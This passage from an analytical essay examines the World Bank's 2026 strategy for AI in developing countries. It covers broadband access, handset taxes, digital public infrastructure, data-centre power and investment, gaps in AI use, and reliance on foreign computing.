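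Some of the Bank's other figures are less useful because they describe the best result rather than the average. It credits an Indian app that screens coughs for tuberculosis with increasing correct diagnoses by "up to 16 percent". IANS (2026) reports savings of "up to $560 per farmer" from AI monsoon forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana. The forecasts still show that farmers can benefit from AI without running it themselves. According to EPIC India, officials in Telangana gave farmers the information several weeks before the rains, and a text message is enough to deliver it.

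Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, 2026). They may not need to own them, but the students in Benin City, the business owners in Kenya and the clinicians in Nairobi were all using large models. Anyone who offers tools like these therefore needs a reliable internet connection and continued access to a foreign company's model.

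### Getting people online

In Singapore, Banga outlined a digital strategy covering access, affordability, ecosystem and AI. The Bank's programme for it, @A Billion, aims to have a billion people using broadband and digital services by 2030. The World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2024) counts 600 million of them under broadband use, leaving 400 million for digital services. Counting people who use the internet is better than counting people who live near a mast. But unless the Bank counts only new users, the total will be a poor measure of how many people it has brought online.

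The Bank says 2.2 billion people don't use the internet, mainly because they cannot afford data or devices. Only 228 million people have no broadband coverage, so about 90% of those offline live in areas with a signal. The Bank also says that 1.4 billion of the people offline are women, which looks too high. The International Telecommunication Union's 2025 estimate that 71% of women use the internet implies that about 1.2 billion do not.

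Access still matters, and a mobile mast depends on the cables that connect it to the wider internet. Most international data travels through undersea cables. Landlocked countries have to reach them across a neighbour's territory, which is why Banga also asks for cross-border links. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared places on and off the land network as new undersea cables reached the coast. Employment rose in the connected places, including among less educated workers, and they found little sign that jobs had simply moved from elsewhere. This is more encouraging than most of the evidence on rural electricity, although places already on the network were probably better able to use faster internet.

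On land, companies need rights of way, or permission to lay cable along roads or across property. Local governments often charge heavily for them. In Nigeria, state governors agreed in 2020 to a fee of 145 naira per metre because some states had been charging many times that. A lower fee costs the Bank nothing and can make a rural line worth building, but local governments lose easily collected revenue.

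The same conflict arises over taxes on handsets and data plans, which Banga told the Singapore audience were "the opposite of what you need to do" to get people online. The taxes fall on people who can least afford them. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, estimates that the cheapest internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries about half a month's income. Kenya exempted handsets from value-added tax in 2009, and purchases more than tripled within about two years, according to a report for GSMA. Phone sales were already growing fast across Africa, so the tax cut explains only part of the increase.

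Banga's advice would be easier to follow if he also said how to replace the lost tax revenue. In the same talk, he listed "domestic resource mobilization", which mostly means collecting more tax at home, among the reforms the Bank wants. A government can follow both pieces of advice by taxing something else, but phone companies are among the easiest businesses to tax in a country where many firms are informal. A reasonable compromise is to exempt only cheap smartphones, as South Africa did in 2025 when it dropped its luxury tax on them. Lower taxes also will not help people who cannot read or who see no use for the internet.

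Banga proposed a centre in Singapore where local talent would build small AI for emerging markets, and planned to raise it with the prime minister that day. The Bank is also piloting a programme in Africa that offers local innovators computing power, data and funding. The two plans partly conflict. Kim and Nagao argue that the best tools come from entrepreneurs who know local conditions, and engineers in Singapore may not know what a clinic in Malawi needs. But Singapore has more engineers, so the centre could be useful if it does the technical work for teams elsewhere.

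### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure, or DPI, belongs to the ecosystem part of the strategy. It usually consists of three systems that many organisations share. An identity system confirms that people are who they claim to be. A payment system moves money between accounts at different banks or phone companies. A data exchange lets one organisation request a person's record from another, ideally with that person's consent.

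The Uttar Pradesh example depends on something like all three. When the farmer orders the insecticide, the cooperative has to know who she is and receive her money. If she wants to buy it on credit, a lender may need her land record or sales history. The state's network uses Beckn, an open set of technical rules that lets a buyer on one app find and deal with a seller on another. Without shared systems, every company would have to build its own, and few would do so for customers who spend 25 rupees at a time.

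This is why Banga treats DPI as the base for private applications. In Singapore, he claimed that Grab, the ride-hailing and payments company, "could not have succeeded" without the country's DPI. That goes too far, since Grab started in Malaysia in 2012 and grew across Southeast Asia while many customers paid in cash. India is a better example because its public payment system, UPI, handles over 20 billion payments a month, mostly through private apps. But two of those apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most of the payments, so a public system does not guarantee much competition among the companies using it.

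A serious objection to DPI is that it can exclude the people it is meant to help. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied the Indian state of Jharkhand, which began requiring a fingerprint check to collect subsidised food. The researchers randomised where the rule applied first. The rule did not reduce theft from the programme, and people who had not yet linked their digital identity to their ration card lost 10% of their benefits on average.

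The same three economists had found much better results in Andhra Pradesh. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), they reported that biometric payment cards made welfare payments faster and reduced theft, without cutting people off. Officials there could still pay people who had no working card, which is an important difference. Exclusion therefore depends heavily on whether people have another way to get the service. If an AI tool uses a farmer registry, tenants and women whose names are not on a land title need another way to use it.

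Privacy is harder to protect, because linking records is much of what makes DPI useful. In October 2025 Banga told the World Bank's governors that the Bank was helping countries fight corruption with digital IDs linked to assets and "AI that connects tax, property, and identity data". Such a system could expose an official who owns undeclared houses. A government could also use it to look for information to use against a journalist or an opponent, and a country with corrupt officials may have few courts willing to stop this.

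Supporters reply that countries can set limits in law and in the system's design. India's Supreme Court upheld the national identity system for welfare in 2018, but barred companies from demanding it and ordered officials to delete records of identity checks after six months. The following year, Parliament let companies use it again on a voluntary basis. Shareef, who led the development of the Maldives' DPI, argues that countries starting now have an advantage here because they have no old systems to replace, and points to Rwanda's state-owned payment switch and its new digital identity, which also covers refugees and stateless people. This seems a more realistic kind of leapfrogging than building a large AI model, but it requires a government to accept limits on its power before the system is in use. One practical limit is to have the identity system answer only yes or no when a clinic or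 shop checks a customer, and to keep no central record of where the check took place.

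## Data centres and the size of the AI divide: the dispute of 2026

Banga's case for small AI rests partly on a prediction that companies will not build data centres for big AI in most developing countries. He put this most bluntly in the remark that IBTimes UK used as the headline of *'It's Not Coming, Trust Me'* (2026) on 24 September. On this view, the biggest AI data centres will stay in countries with rich power grids. The World Bank also regards frontier-scale facilities, those large enough for the most advanced models, as out of reach for most emerging markets.

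How much this matters depends on whether a country wants to use AI, host it or build it. Using AI means that people there send questions to a model, which may run anywhere. Hosting means having the data centres in the country, and building means training models. Malaysia hosts data centres for foreign companies, while many Nigerians use models that Americans built and run. Banga's prediction is about hosting AI and building frontier models. It does not address how much people can achieve by using models hosted elsewhere.

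### The power a data centre needs

Electricity is a large part of the problem. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh)

How many homes that would supply depends on what each home gets. *Beyond Connections*, the World Bank study behind Mission 300's minimum standard, gives a daily minimum for each tier of service. Over a year, the minimums work out as follows:

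| Service | Minimum use per household | Households that 876 million kWh would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: a light and phone charging | 4.4 kWh | 200 million |
| Tier 2: also a fan or television | 73 kWh | 12 million |
| Tier 3: also a refrigerator or water pump | 365 kWh | 2.4 million |

The 300 million people in Mission 300's target make up 60 million households of five. At Tier 1, these households would together use as much electricity as one 30-megawatt data centre. At Tier 3, which is closer to what Banga means by productive electricity, they would use the same amount as data centres totalling 2.5 gigawatts. Obinna Isiadinso, who leads IFC's data centre investments, says in Cool Vector's *Emerging Markets Need More Data Centers* that Northern Virginia alone has 3 or 4 gigawatts of data centres.

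A data centre would not take electricity away from that many homes, because about half of Mission 300's connections should come from solar systems and mini-grids, which a data centre in the capital cannot draw on. It needs a large supply at one site, day and night, from a grid that rarely fails. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach a gigawatt. Kenya's peak demand in 2025 was roughly 2.4 gigawatts.

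### Where companies are building

Companies are nevertheless building many data centres in emerging markets. In *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, a paper for IFC, Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) count almost 3,000 since 2000, over half of them from the past few years. Yearly investment rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of about $31 billion in 2024. Emerging markets also have roughly 40% of the data centre projects announced by foreign investors. The Free Press Journal reports an S&P Global Ratings estimate that planned projects in emerging markets amount to nearly twice the world's current operating capacity. S&P also says that opposition in rich countries is pushing operators to look elsewhere.

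This is weaker evidence against Banga than it appears, because the IFC researchers warn that companies may delay or drop some of the announced projects. BNP Paribas cites an International Energy Agency forecast that about 85% of new capacity up to 2030 will go to three regions that already dominate, leaving little for emerging countries other than China. Foreign investors also favour a few countries, chiefly Malaysia, India and Brazil. Microsoft alone has promised India $17.5 billion. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, attracted about $33 billion, or 4%, of the roughly $800 billion that foreign investors announced between 2016 and September 2025.

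Banga is probably right about most countries, and almost certainly about the poorest. But his prediction goes too far for emerging markets as a group, since China already has one of the world's largest data centre industries and India is getting a substantial one. Banga had acknowledged in January that both might be exceptions.

### How wide the gap is

Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT usage, according to the World Bank's best-known figure on AI use, which it repeated in April 2026. Those countries have about 8% of the world's people, so the average person there uses ChatGPT less than an eighth as much as the average person worldwide. Liu and Wang (2024) found the same share in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a study for the Bank based on estimated visits to AI websites. Counting visits misses people who use AI through WhatsApp or another app.

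In its *Economic Index* of September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its own data to compare each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of working-age people, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these figures probably overstate the gap in everyday use of AI.

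Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the "Global South", up from 22.9% and 13.1% six months earlier. It bases these estimates on anonymous data from devices, adjusted for how many people own one. Microsoft called this a widening divide, and the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But both shares grew by about 8%, so the North's rate stayed at 1.75 times the South's. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though from a very low base.

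The gap between firms seems smaller. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that one in five small firms in the six developing economies the Bank surveyed uses an AI chatbot, only modestly below the American share. Most of this use is for shallow tasks such as searching, writing and translating. The Bank's enterprise surveys also normally exclude informal businesses, which are the majority in poor countries.

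Hosting is much more unequal. The Bank estimates that low- and middle-income countries hold 23% of data centre capacity, but China probably accounts for most of that. Data centres in China used 102 of the 416 terawatt-hours used by data centres worldwide in 2024, on International Energy Agency estimates that Aykut and colleagues reproduce, although electricity use and capacity are different measures. Those in Africa used about 1.4 terawatt-hours, or 0.3%. India produces about a fifth of the world's data but has about 3% of data centre capacity, according to CSIS. The 24 poorest economies together have less than 0.1%, as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports from the Bank's June outlook.

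These counts include the ordinary servers that store bank records and videos. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins looked specifically for AI chips by checking which chips the leading cloud companies rented out in each location. A few countries had the chips best suited to training, some had only chips better suited to running finished models, and most had neither.

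Building AI models is the most unequal part of the divide. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The count favours models that advance the field or are widely cited, so it misses most small local ones. InkubaLM, which African developers built from scratch for African languages, has 400 million parameters and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about a millionth of the compute needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Developers in poorer countries can therefore build models, but not ones that compete with the best from OpenAI or Google.

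### The World Development Report 2026

The Bank published its most prominent annual study, the *World Development Report*, on 4 August. In it, the Bank advises developing countries to "adopt and adapt, then advance". Adopting means using existing tools. Adapting means changing them to fit local languages, laws and conditions, which the Bank expects to bring the biggest benefits. In Nigeria, for example, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which the Bank considers unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

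The headline claim, that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, is about access to expertise, not income. A country can take generations to train enough doctors, judges and farm advisers, whereas software could spread some of their knowledge much faster. The Bank makes a more modest claim about growth, which is that even in its worst-case estimates, developing economies' potential growth exceeds the poor average of the early 2020s.

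The evidence for the larger claim is thin. In Bangladesh, AI imaging raised the number of patients that clinics could screen each day for diabetic eye disease by 40%. This result is useful but covers one task, and by the Bank's own count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

In announcing the report, the World Bank (2026) said the claim also depends on governments quickly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. In the report, the Bank describes building such foundations as slow, continuous work. It is hard to see how a country could finish this work and gain the benefits within the same decade, although it could start with the towns that already have power.

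The Bank's historical comparison has a similar weakness. The Bank says that electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. But a technology can reach a country without reaching many of its people, as the lack of electricity connections in Africa shows.

In the report, the Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if countries' exposure to AI and rates of adoption stay as they are. Developing economies would still be better off than without AI, but they would fall further behind, which was Banga's worry at the Lowy Institute.

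Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, has nevertheless urged developing countries to "adopt an optimistic mindset" and called AI a "lifeline". He had been gloomier in June, when the Axios story quoted a warning that this decade "might already be lost". Banga has generally sounded less enthusiastic. He was not certain that countries could use AI to leapfrog, and according to EconoTimes he told CNBC in October that it would be "transformative and profitable" but with setbacks along the way. The two men's advice is almost the same, but Gill may be trying to get governments to act, while Banga also has to dissuade them from building data centres they cannot power.

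### Relying on other people's computers

The main objection to Banga's emphasis on local inputs is that people can use a large model that runs abroad, as the students in Nigeria and the business owners in Kenya did.

Falling prices strengthen the objection. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. At that price, a dollar buys over 28,000 answers of 500 tokens each. For simple questions, the phone and the data plan now cost far more than the AI.

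More demanding work can cost much more, because an AI agent that spends hours on a programming job can use millions of tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million, a job that takes five million tokens costs $50, which is over half the average monthly income even at the top of the Bank's low-income band. Cheap answers could therefore become common everywhere while firms in rich countries buy most of the expensive work.

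Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are one way to avoid relying on a foreign service. A company or government cannot easily withdraw a model once people have copies. Running one takes far less hardware than a frontier data centre holds. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 gigabytes of memory, which two high-end AI chips can provide. A ministry could run one for its own staff on a small server, though serving a whole country would take many more servers. The World Bank suggests that local developers start from open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but warns that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

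Banga answered in Singapore that governments might not always let data cross borders freely. Mastercard faced such a restriction in India while he worked there. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. In 2021, when Banga was Mastercard's executive chairman, the central bank barred the company from taking on new Indian customers because it had not complied. The ban lasted almost a year.

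Other governments have since moved in the same direction. China requires security reviews before companies send certain kinds of data abroad. Since April 2025 the United States has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health, location and other sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. Banga's forecast had therefore partly come true before he made it. But most of these rules cover only sensitive data or transfers to particular rival countries. India's 2023 privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government has restricted the destination. Farmers will probably still be able to send photographs of leaves abroad, but hospitals may not be able to send patient records.

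Governments can also restrict the AI itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, and then began promoting exports of American AI. The change favoured most buyers, but it also showed how quickly their access can change. Countries that host their own data centres are exposed too, because they still have to import the chips.

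Banga's reply implies that some local computing is more valuable. If a clinic cannot send records abroad and no large data centre is coming, it needs a model that runs on a phone or a nearby server. Small AI as Banga defines it meets that need, but the tools that rely on a large foreign model do not.

The Bank recommends reducing dependence by buying from several countries and making sure that one supplier can replace another. It cites India's UPI payment system as a model. This approach would help if a company raised its prices or withdrew, but not if a country's own law required the data to stay there.

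### Who should pay for compute

Some people want development lenders to help poorer countries host more data centres. *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (Militzer, 2026) argues that development banks must rethink how they finance AI. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body proposed a global AI fund, partly to pay for shared computing, and African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund of their own. India has a $1.2 billion public programme that gives local developers and researchers subsidised access to AI chips.

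CSIS offers an argument for such spending. AI runs on physical assets, and their location helps determine who profits from it and who bears the risks. On this view, a country that settles for small AI may remain a customer permanently, and its engineers may leave for places where they can train models. The fear is reasonable, but a foreign-owned data centre is a poor remedy. The owner decides who can rent the chips, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Public compute avoids some of these problems by reserving chips for local researchers and firms, but governments risk paying for chips that few people use and that newer ones soon outperform.

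Countries could lower the cost of data centres by sharing them. Mahesh Uttamchandani, the Bank's regional digital director, argued that "not every country is going to warrant its own data centers" and suggested that neighbours might share power and water (Fortune, 2025). A shared centre would suit small countries well, provided their governments let data cross the border.

The Bank already invests in data centres on a small scale. Isiadinso's team at IFC has done so since 2005 and now holds roughly $400 million in them, out of $3 billion in digital infrastructure. Microsoft's pledge to India alone is over 40 times IFC's data-centre holdings. In 2025 IFC agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in African countries including Ethiopia and Mozambique. Isiadinso considers emerging markets significantly underinvested. That view is compatible with "it's not coming",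 because centres like Raxio's mostly serve banks, telecoms companies and ordinary cloud services. They are far too small to train a frontier model, but could run modest open-weight ones.

Opponents of data centres worry about power and water. ORF Middle East, a think tank, expects the strain on electricity grids to be most acute in the Global South, but BNP Paribas calls the effect on emerging countries' electricity markets marginal so far. That is true on average, but data centres are concentrated in certain places. Jie Tang, a World Bank energy manager, said in Eco-Business' *Data centres are reshaping the Asean Power Grid’s forecasts, say global financiers* that demand from AI data centres is already changing how governments in Southeast Asia forecast their power needs. The IFC researchers warn that the added load on a weak grid could bring more outages and higher bills for households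 and small businesses.

Some large data centres also consume billions of litres of water a year for cooling. In 2024, a Chilean court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago over its possible effect on the city's groundwater. The company said it would redesign the project to use air cooling, which saves water but generally uses more electricity.

A data centre can also help a grid. A utility with one large customer that reliably pays its bills can borrow more easily to build a power plant, which many African utilities struggle to do. Whether households gain depends on the contract. Texas makes large users share the cost of expanding the grid, and Oregon has a separate tariff for them so that residents do not pay for large users' upgrades. A poor country competing for its first big data centre will find it harder to insist on such terms.
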